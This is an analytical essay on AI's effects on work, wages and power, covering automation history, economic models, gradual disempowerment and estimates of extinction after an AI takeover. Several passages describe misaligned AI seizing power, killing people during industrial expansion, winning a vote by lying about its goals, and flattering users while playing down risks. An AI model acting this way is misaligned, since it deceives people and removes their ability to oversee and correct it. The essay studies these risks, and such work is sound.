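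Cheaper cloth had increased employment because people wanted much more of it, but people can eat only so much food. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen finds that employment in the American textile, steel and car industries grew along with productivity while falling prices brought in enough new demand, then fell once buyers had most of what they wanted.

Most people who left farming, or whose parents did, found other work. Manufacturing's share of the workforce rose from under 12% in 1820 to 26% in 1920, and later most jobs were in services. The economist David Autor estimates that about six in ten of the jobs people do today did not exist in 1940, as SciTechDaily reports.

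### Why there is no case of all labour losing its role

| What counts as a case | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, nineteenth century | 98% |
| Occupation | US occupations eliminated by automation, 1950–2010 | 0.4% |
| Job | Young women's operator jobs in a city after it switched | 50–80% |
| Person | Operators out of work ten years later because of the switch | about 4% |
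| Industry | Farming's share of US workers, 1900–2000 | 95% |
| All human labour | None | 0 cases |

People who expect AI to leave plenty of work for humans often cite the last row. In two centuries, machines have never made human labour as a whole redundant, and every prediction that they would do so has been wrong.

Even taken at face value, the count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Steam power, electricity and computers could be counted as three trials, none of which ended in a general loss of work. The calculation that gave 67% after the single case of humans among other animals would then give an expected rate of 20%. With ten such trials, it would give 8%.

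The denominator is also a problem. These technologies never put human labour as a whole at risk, because none of them could do everything a worker can. Steam engines could not keep accounts, and computers could not cook or clean, so people who lost one kind of work could move to another that machines did badly. If the reference class is technologies able to replace labour in general, it has no past members, and the base rate is 0/0, which is undefined.

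The economist David Ricardo saw this distinction. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think the distress of the handloom weavers probably influenced him.

New kinds of work will probably keep appearing, but they will employ people only if people can do them better or more cheaply than a machine. Former operators could become typists because no machine could type a letter from dictation. Education has also helped people to adapt. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, found that technology in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for better-paid occupations and for those that required more schooling. If AI can also do educated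 work, and can learn a new task faster than a person can retrain, education may no longer help people adapt. People might keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them, as with live sport or religious services, but nobody knows how many people these jobs would employ.

### Wages under full automation

Since history has no case of full automation, economists have to use models. The economist Pascual Restrepo sets out one in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute keeps growing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

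1. Some work is a bottleneck, which means that the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it. Producing energy is a likely example. Other work, perhaps including theatre, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it.
2. While compute is scarce, people still do some of the bottleneck work. Their wages may rise, because the rest of the economy depends on them.
3. As compute becomes more plentiful, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work.
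4. From then on, total income grows in line with compute, and extra workers add very little.
5. An employer will not pay a worker more than it would cost to have AI do the same job. Wages therefore settle at the value of the compute that could replace the worker.
6. Total pay stops growing while total income continues to grow, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

A simplified version of the last three steps is

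total income = v × (C + c × L)

where C is the amount of compute, L is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to do one worker's job and v is what a unit of compute earns in a year. Each worker's wage is then v × c. Suppose there are 100 workers, each job takes one unit of compute, and a unit earns $50,000.

| Units of compute | Total income | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
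| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

Total income rises fiftyfold, everyone still has a job and nobody's pay changes. By the definition used for horses, these workers keep their economic role as long as $50,000 covers the cost of employing them. But if all of them stopped working, the economy in the last row would shrink by only 1%.

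The wage could also be much lower. If better software could do a worker's job with a tenth of a unit, and a unit still earned $50,000 elsewhere, the wage would fall to $5,000. The formula allows wages below the cost of living, just as comparative advantage did not guarantee that a horse's work would cover the cost of its feed.

Wages fare worse in other models. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. In all of these models, total income can rise sharply while labour's share shrinks, but the level of wages depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

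### Losing work and living worse

About 38% of American adults neither have a job nor are looking for one. Many are retired, and plenty live comfortably on pensions, savings or property. They have no economic role in the sense used here, but they have a claim on what other people and machines produce.

The last row of the table shows how much depends on that claim. The compute earns $495 million a year. If the 100 workers own it in equal shares, each receives $4.95 million on top of a $50,000 wage, and giving up work would reduce their income by only 1%. If somebody else owns it, each worker has only the wage, although their economic role is the same.

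Average living standards can also rise while some workers become worse off. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms got into trouble. Several years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise. If 5 out of 100 workers who each earned $50,000 had the same loss and the other 95 got a 2% raise, average pay would go up by 0.65%, even though 5% of the workers had lost a quarter of their income.

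Average wages can also take a long time to recover. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a review by Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who note that, by many estimates, wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the delay partly to politics, since fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively over pay. They also point out that wages leave out some of the harm, since factory workers had long hours, dangerous conditions and little control over their day.

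### Jobs and forecasts in late 2026

AI has not yet caused a general loss of work in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people a month whom US employers normally lay off or dismiss.

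Company announcements are a poor measure of how many workers AI has replaced. A firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a firm that stops hiring has no layoffs to report.

Some evidence suggests that the effect began with hiring. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, summarized by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Among telephone operators, by contrast, the women already in the job suffered and later entrants adapted. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but with no clear link to whether their employers used AI, so something else may explain part of the decline.

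Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed survey so far of what experts expect. The team included researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 401 members of the public.

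Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average and superforecasters 12.6%. Everyone then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the median forecasts for labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and yearly economic growth.

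| Group | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–2049 | Growth, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 60.0% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Labour force participation was about 62% at the time of the survey. An ageing population would lower it even without AI, and economists expected 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress was slow. The difference between 59.2% and 55% is about 10 million American workers. The Congressional Budget Office projects participation of about 62% in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

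Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the typical respondent in every group expects more than half of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. That is a large change, but much smaller than the 89% fall in the number of farm horses. Some economists expect a much larger fall in participation. The economists' combined forecasts for the rapid scenario give about a 14% chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of the scenario itself gives about 2%, although rapid progress could also come after 2030.

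Participation is an incomplete measure of people's economic role because it leaves out the value of their work. All 100 workers in the simplified model would count as participating even when together they earned 1% of total income. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted, about 3%, completed the survey, and those who spend eight hours on it may not be typical. AI has also advanced quickly since February 2026, so the 14% may already be out of date. Updating it would not settle the main disagreement, because Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how soon it would arrive.

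Economists' policy preferences fit their expectation that most people will still have work. About 72% supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, while 37% supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Retraining can restore an economic role only if there are still jobs that people do better or more cheaply than AI, whereas a basic income could protect people's welfare even without such jobs.

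## Whether losing work leads to losing power, and losing power to extinction

A basic income protects people only while whoever controls the money keeps paying it. Some researchers therefore think widespread loss of work would lead to people losing power, and some think losing power would end in extinction. No past group has gone through the whole sequence, so the case for it rests mostly on arguments about each step.

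A standard rule of probability connects the last two outcomes:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction given no takeover)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems seize power against human intentions, and a 0.5% chance of extinction if they don't. If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, the total chance of extinction would be 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.005, or about 3%. The rows below differ only in the chance of extinction given takeover.

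| Extinction given takeover | Extinction after a takeover | Extinction without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.45% | about 1% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 0.45% | about 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.45% | about 5.5% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.45% | about 10% |

Two people who give takeover the same probability can therefore disagree tenfold about extinction. The second half of the formula adds little here because 0.5% is so low. But humans could also lose power without any AI system seizing it, and the formula counts that as "no takeover". Someone who thought this slower route often led to extinction might put the chance of extinction without a takeover at 5%. That would add 4.5 percentage points to the total, more than takeover adds in the first two rows.

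### From work to power

Companies serve people largely because people have wages to spend, and governments serve them partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove both reasons even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
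2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying.
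6. If all these systems drift the same way, people end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

They describe three ways governments depend on their citizens, all of which AI could weaken. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. And it relies on human officials and judges to apply the law, who can use discretion when a rule would be cruel. AI could replace people in all three roles, and elections could still continue.

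This result can come about without anyone wanting it. A firm that keeps human managers because it is loyal to them may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human commanders may lose a war.

One remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone else, much as Leontief proposed for displaced workers. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, so the state would have leverage over them instead of the other way round.

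Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. The wage model in which labour's share of income fell to 1% while everyone's pay stayed the same could describe the economic side of relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and supply chains for things that only humans need break down. Only the absolute kind leads directly to extinction, and the step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least developed part of the argument.

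*the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a blog post about the paper, is more pessimistic. According to the post, gradual disempowerment is the default outcome even if developers get AI to do what its users want, and humans are unlikely to survive it for long. If so, the second half of the formula could easily be larger than the first.

### Oil-rich states as a test

Kulveit compares countries run mostly by AI to today's oil states, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. In his view, governments that can fund themselves from oil, without taxing most of the population, are more likely to be authoritarian. Political scientists have studied that claim for decades, so it is one of the few parts of the argument that anyone can check against data.

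In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil were much more likely to have authoritarian governments, even after he adjusted for other factors, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces demands for a say in government. It also pays for security forces. Finally, it can make a country richer without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them politically active.

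Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected to this kind of design in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) because countries differ in lasting ways that may affect both their politics and their reliance on oil. For example, one country may have been a monarchy for centuries before it found oil, while another without oil has long been a democracy. Comparing the two makes oil look harmful to democracy, although neither country's system of government ever changed.

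Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with itself over time, using data on resource wealth from 1800 to 2006. They found no tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. An earlier draft, Haber and Menaldo (2008), likewise reports no tendency for resource wealth to undermine existing democracies or impede transitions to democracy.

Andersen and Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo's own analysis shows a harmful effect, but the long period hides it. They argue that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries and began to collect the profits themselves. A later reanalysis that filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates supported them.

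If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the money from AI. A government that owned the AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalization. A government that had to tax a few private AI companies would depend on those companies rather than on its citizens.

Much of this research also studies whether authoritarian countries with oil are less likely to become democracies. The worry about AI involves a different outcome, that people who already have power will lose it, so democracies that struck oil are a closer match. Norway discovered large reserves in 1969 and is still a democracy. Venezuela held competitive elections for about four decades while it depended on oil, then became authoritarian. There are too few such countries to give a reliable rate.

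The evidence from oil also covers only one of the three ties, taxes. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, and a ruler whose army refuses to shoot can fall however much oil the country sells. If oil weakens democracy by replacing taxes alone, AI that also replaced the army could weaken it more. If oil has no effect, that would be mildly reassuring about taxes but would leave the other two ties untested.

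### Whether anyone would keep power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that all humans would lose power. The income would go to whoever owns the machines, and humans own them by default. Even if AI systems could earn and keep money, developers could add more systems so quickly that competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax that pay.

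On this view, power would end up with a few owners, executives and officials. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to go wrong, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The reply treats the disempowerment of everyone, by AI that does what people intend, as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend).

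One of the paper's co-authors answered that companies and governments, not individual people, build and use most AI systems. These organizations have their own interests, including survival, and they serve people less reliably than it seems. An AI system could obey its company perfectly and still help push people out of decisions. The co-author also doubted that ordinary investors could keep their share by owning a bit of everything, because an economy changing so fast is hard to track.

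The reply itself describes a case its writer found more convincing than expected. In it, dozens of companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks, and people come to prefer them. People who insist on honest systems deploy less AI and fall behind those who don't. Over time, a growing share of the economy goes to things that no human values.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as disempowerment. If a few hundred people controlled everything, humanity as a species would still have power, but well over 99.99% of people would not. This outcome would count as disempowerment of individuals but not of the species.

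The reply also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026) broadens this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He points out that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people who feel threatened organize, vote and strike, so he expects conflict and reversals long before the process is complete.

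There are already signs of resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But 77% were worried about electricity costs, so much of this opposition may disappear if that worry is addressed.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason why resistance might come too late. When public debate looks slow and angry, officials find it reasonable to leave more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making those decisions and become less able to challenge the results. Eventually they can't take the decisions back, even though they still have the vote.

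*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the winning teams are those whose human members have stopped applying their own values, important work could gradually diverge from what people want while humans are still officially doing it.

It is unclear how strong resistance would be or whether it would come in time. Losing work could plausibly lead to losing power, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that machines can take over tasks.

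### From power to survival

In 2025, Redwood Research published *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who described it as speculative and low-effort. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems take over, there is about a 25% chance that humans go extinct, and that about half of all people die on average across the possible outcomes.

He considers three ways in which people might die, and discusses industrial expansion at greatest length. AI systems with all the power might cover the planet with factories and power plants, which could boil the oceans or use up everything people need to live. He thinks this would kill everyone if the AI systems didn't care about people at all and nobody else gave them a reason to spare humanity.

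But keeping people alive would be very cheap. He estimates that it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would cost well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach in space. So even a tiny preference for human survival might be enough. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- There is about an 85% chance that the systems have at least a slight reason to keep humans alive. They might care a little themselves, or others who care, such as alien civilizations, might trade with them for it.
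- There is about a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough. The systems might be very impatient, or locked in a race with each other, or simply never get round to it. The possibility that they care a lot reduces this to about 15%.
- Multiplying 85% by 85% gives about a 72% chance that people are spared. Some systems may also not want to expand quickly, which raises it a little.

This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.

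The AI systems might also actively want people dead or drastically changed, perhaps because of something they picked up in training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and gives it a 4% chance of causing extinction. Finally, the takeover itself could be violent, since killing people might make it easier to win or stay in power. He expects this violence to kill about a quarter of people on average if expansion doesn't cause extinction, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of all people.

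Most of this depends on the 85% chance that AI systems would care at least slightly about humans. A reader who commented on the notes put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, arguing that training that gave the systems a real concern for humans would probably have worked well enough to prevent the takeover. Replacing 85% with 15% gives only a 13% chance that people are spared. Industrial expansion would then kill a large share of humanity in most takeovers.

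Greenblatt counts humans as extinct only if everyone dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as alive if they agreed to have their minds copied into computers, or if they live in a shelter on a planet with no oceans. Someone who counted only people with living human bodies as alive would get a higher extinction rate from the same scenarios.

Levin, another writer on AI risk, responded to Greenblatt in 2026 with a forecast in which superintelligent AI most likely kills either almost nobody or almost everybody. Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny number survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die.

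The reasoning is that people would fight back before the oceans boiled, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill everyone. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half the passengers. Levin also doubts that the AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies each choice would lose it, because current systems often misbehave erratically.

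Levin puts expected deaths given takeover at about 89%. That figure matches a calculation that treats the first two groups as takeovers and leaves out the third. If half of people die in the middle group, then

(29% + 4%) ÷ (29% + 8%) = 89%

But an AI system might take power without killing many people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers of this kind, the expected deaths would be 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. Some of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may come from the denominator. The rest comes mainly from Levin's view that a takeover would rarely kill only some people.

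Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They argue in their book that developers can't choose precisely what such a system wants, so it will end up with strange goals that actual humans do little to satisfy. People would also use up resources it wanted and could build a rival.

Yudkowsky also answers the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take few of its resources. In a 2024 essay, he compared this to expecting a man with $170 billion to hand over $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. Greenblatt agrees that an AI would also need some motive to spare humans, so the two disagree about whether it would have one. Greenblatt calls it implausible that a takeover is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and does not find the replies he has heard very compelling.

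None of these estimates is based on past cases, because only humans have ever conquered human groups. With the 10% chance of takeover used earlier, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover makes the total extinction risk about 3%. Levin's figures imply a chance of at most 78% (29 ÷ 37), which makes the total at most about 8%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect near-certain death after a takeover, which makes the total just over 10%, but they would also put the chance of takeover far higher than 10% if anyone builds superintelligent AI.

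### Living well without power

If people survived the loss of power, they might still live well. Oil states again provide some evidence. Qatar's citizens can't vote out their ruler, but they pay no income tax, receive free health care and usually live past 80. Equatorial Guinea also has oil and a ruler its citizens can't vote out, but much of its population is poor and life expectancy is in the low 60s. In both countries, citizens' welfare depends heavily on what the ruler does with the oil money and how many people share it.

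Some people think AI would rule better than humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand control to AI that shared human aims could be a grave mistake. Such a system might cure diseases and prevent wars that human governments would not. On this view, losing power could leave people better off than they were before, and better off than they would have been if they had kept it.

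The opposing answer is that people without power can't correct a mistake. Suppose there is a 99% chance each year that the AI systems in charge keep treating people well, and nobody can do anything if they stop. The chance of a hundred good years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A government that voters can remove may behave badly more often, but its bad periods can end. But the conclusion depends on the yearly figure. An AI system might be far more consistent than a human dynasty, and at 99.99% a year the chance of a good century would be about 99%.

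Kulveit and colleagues think even a comfortable life without power would be an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards what they value. They compare people in the more extreme version of such a life to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

In a gentler comparison, Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, imagines that Americans could press a button to make China the world's dominant power permanently, and in exchange get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than they have ever had. Someone who would refuse values control for its own sake and would probably count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if everyone lived well, though someone who accepted might not.

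### Handing over power by choice

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give AI control in exchange for its benefits. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. Altman called curing cancer in exchange for all human control "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

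Amodei replied on 25 November that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should answer to democratic processes. Castro reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports much of the second kind, with limits. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by the article.

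The distinction is clear for a single car. It becomes less clear as tasks add up, because a country that leaves its medicine, research, defence and investment to AI may have little left to govern. The test that Sienicki and Sienicki use, whether people can still take the decisions back, is more useful here. Some invented cases show how it differs from the test for a takeover:

| Case | AI takeover? | Permanent disempowerment? |
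|---|---|---|
| A parliament lets AI set the budget and can take the job back | No | No |
| Voters hand power for good to AI that acts as they intended | No | Yes |
| Companies each delegate a little more until nobody can reverse it | No, if the AI acts as intended | Yes |
| An AI system wins a vote by lying about its goals, then can't be removed | Yes | Yes |

Greenblatt's definition of takeover also leaves out power that AI systems buy from humans in deals they largely honour. A forecaster who counts only takeovers would therefore miss the second and third cases, even though people permanently lose control in both. Carlsmith's premise also leaves out the second case, because it covers only unintended disempowerment.

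The second row assumes the choice is free, which is hard to establish. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay by the company's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, describes a firm whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. Its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and so do the owners of every competing firm. Each firm would hand over control voluntarily, and together they would end human control over commerce without anyone having chosen that outcome.

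Dean Ball thinks many people in the AI industry expect AI to sideline humans. In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they share a sense that this is inevitable, not a belief that it is good. An AI company employee interviewed in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) fits that description. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently, which he did not prefer but thought much better than everyone dying.

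Some writers dispute that those are the only options. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi argues that AI companies have no workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent systems, and that the only real alternative is not to build them. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the related objection that a truly democratic process would begin by asking people whether they want such systems at all, and that no company has put that to a vote.

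A vote would help but might not settle the matter, because people can agree to a transfer without agreeing on what they are transferring, as happened with the Treaty of Waitangi.

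## Published estimates built from historical cases

Greenblatt, Levin and Yudkowsky reached their figures by reasoning about what AI systems would want. In 2023 Freitas-Groff took the opposite approach and built estimates from historical cases. He gives separate figures for two outcomes by 2070:

| Outcome | Range | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 | about 0.03% to 4% |
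| AI controls resources that humans now control | 5% to 60% | about 16% to 26% |

Freitas-Groff was surprised by how far the second row exceeded the first. His work won a $37,500 second prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, ran to find challenges to its own views on AI. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and encourages readers to adjust the numbers.

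### Six reference classes

He uses six classes of things that superhuman AI might resemble:

- **New intelligent species.** He looks at the share of other species that died out when a more capable one appeared, and at how much land and biomass the newcomer took.
- **Known threats to humanity.** These include asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons.
- **Governments and companies.** They combine many minds, so he treats them as superhuman intelligences and measures how much spending, employment and property they control.
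- **Past inventions.** He estimates how often a threatening invention caused extinction and how often a major one transformed the world.
- **AI systems so far.** He extrapolates from deaths in recorded AI incidents, and from the share of work that machines could automate.
- **Product defects.** He looks at how often cars, medicines and meat turn out to be unsafe.

The next table gives his average for each class over the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

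| Reference class | Extinction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known threats to humanity | 0.005% | – |
| Product defects | 2.3% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |

To combine them, he starts from equal weights, reduces the weight of estimates that largely repeat each other, and then adjusts for how convincing he finds each class. He gives the most weight to new species, the second most to known threats, and far less to the other classes.

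He also has to decide how fast AI would act, because humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world. For the control figures, he gives half the weight to the possibility that AI would be as slow as a new species, and so would control almost nothing after fifty years. He gives the other half to the possibility that AI would do as much computation in those fifty years as humans have in their whole history. This lowers the control figure for new species from 12% to 6%.

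The fifty years start when superhuman AI first exists, so someone who expects it in 2050, for example, would need lower figures for 2070.

### Dividing by the other apes

Freitas-Groff's reference class is intelligent species in general, so he averages the 50% loss of large mammal species over the eight living great ape species to get 6.25%, or over about 450 primate species to get 0.11%. These averages are correct for a randomly chosen ape or primate species but a poor guide to an AI more capable than any of them. He partly accepts this, since he thinks humans are probably the most useful case and notes that the one species to cause mass extinction is probably also the most intelligent.

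The result also depends on how biologists classify animals. He repeats the calculation with genera, taking 67% as the share of large mammal genera that disappeared. Dividing by the four living genera of great ape gives 16.8%, close to the 1 in 6 at the top of his range. Counting the same extinctions by genus instead of species makes the estimate almost three times as high.

He keeps the divided and undivided figures and averages them in two ways. The three figures for large mammal species show how much the method matters if each has equal weight:

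- The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by three: (50% + 6.25% + 0.11%) ÷ 3 = 18.8%.
- The geometric mean first turns each probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.042, which is a probability of 4.0%.

Very small numbers lower the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next lowest figure in the class. Across all the classes, his geometric mean for extinction is 0.03% and his arithmetic mean is 4%, more than 100 times higher.

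The arithmetic mean is better if the figures represent rival theories, only one of which is true. A one-in-three chance that the risk is 50% makes the overall risk almost 17% even if the other two figures are close to zero. The geometric mean makes more sense if the figures are rough measurements of the same thing. The 50% and the 0.11% come from the same count of extinctions and differ only in what they assume AI resembles, so they are more like rival theories. That makes 4% easier to defend than 0.03% for anyone who accepts his weights.

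Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but he preferred to show the whole spread of possible risks. The spread is useful extra information, but how much to spend on prevention still depends heavily on the mean.

### Whether AI control is likelier than extinction

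The gap between extinction and control almost disappears in the class Freitas-Groff trusts most, new intelligent species, where his arithmetic means are 6.69% for extinction and 5.99% for control. With no time limit, they are 8.9% and 12%. His geometric means for fifty years reverse the headline result, with extinction at 0.52% and control at 0.014%.

Most of the gap comes from the other classes. Governments and companies have a control figure of 20% and no extinction figure. Known threats have only an extinction figure, which lowers the extinction average. AI systems so far have a control figure of 30.5% and an extinction figure of 0.07%, but he considers the second uninformative because he had to extrapolate from at most a few dozen recorded fatal incidents to the deaths of 8 billion people.

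With equal weights, the figures in the table average 2.6% for extinction and 17.5% for control, almost a sevenfold difference. Only new species and past inventions have reasonably usable figures for both outcomes. Those two classes alone average 5.3% for extinction and 9.8% for control, less than a twofold difference.

His summary also seems to contain two mistakes. It gives a geometric mean of 26% for control over fifty years, but this should fall between the ten-year figure of 0.8% and the figure with no time limit, 3.3%. Combining his four control classes with equal weights gives about 5%, while leaving out new species gives 27%, so he may have omitted that class by accident.

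The other mistake works in the opposite direction. He gives an average of 30.5% for AI's share of the economy, which can't be right because the lowest estimate in that class is 34.3%. The seven estimates he lists have a simple average of 58%. Using that figure would raise the equal-weight average for control from 17.5% to about 24%.

A more basic problem is that his figure for extinction is a probability, while his figure for control is mostly an expected share. The expected share is 20% if AI is certain to run 20% of the economy, but also if AI has a 20% chance of running all of it and an 80% chance of running none. Both cases would contribute the same number to his average, although only the second involves any chance of a takeover. For past inventions, he uses the chance that an invention transforms the world, but writing and steam power did that without taking control away from people.

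The share also depends on what he measures. Humans use about half of the world's habitable land, but humans and their domesticated animals make up only 0.016% of the weight of all living things. One of his measures for governments is the share of people who are citizens of some country, which is 99.9%, but most citizens would probably say that their government controls less of their lives than that.

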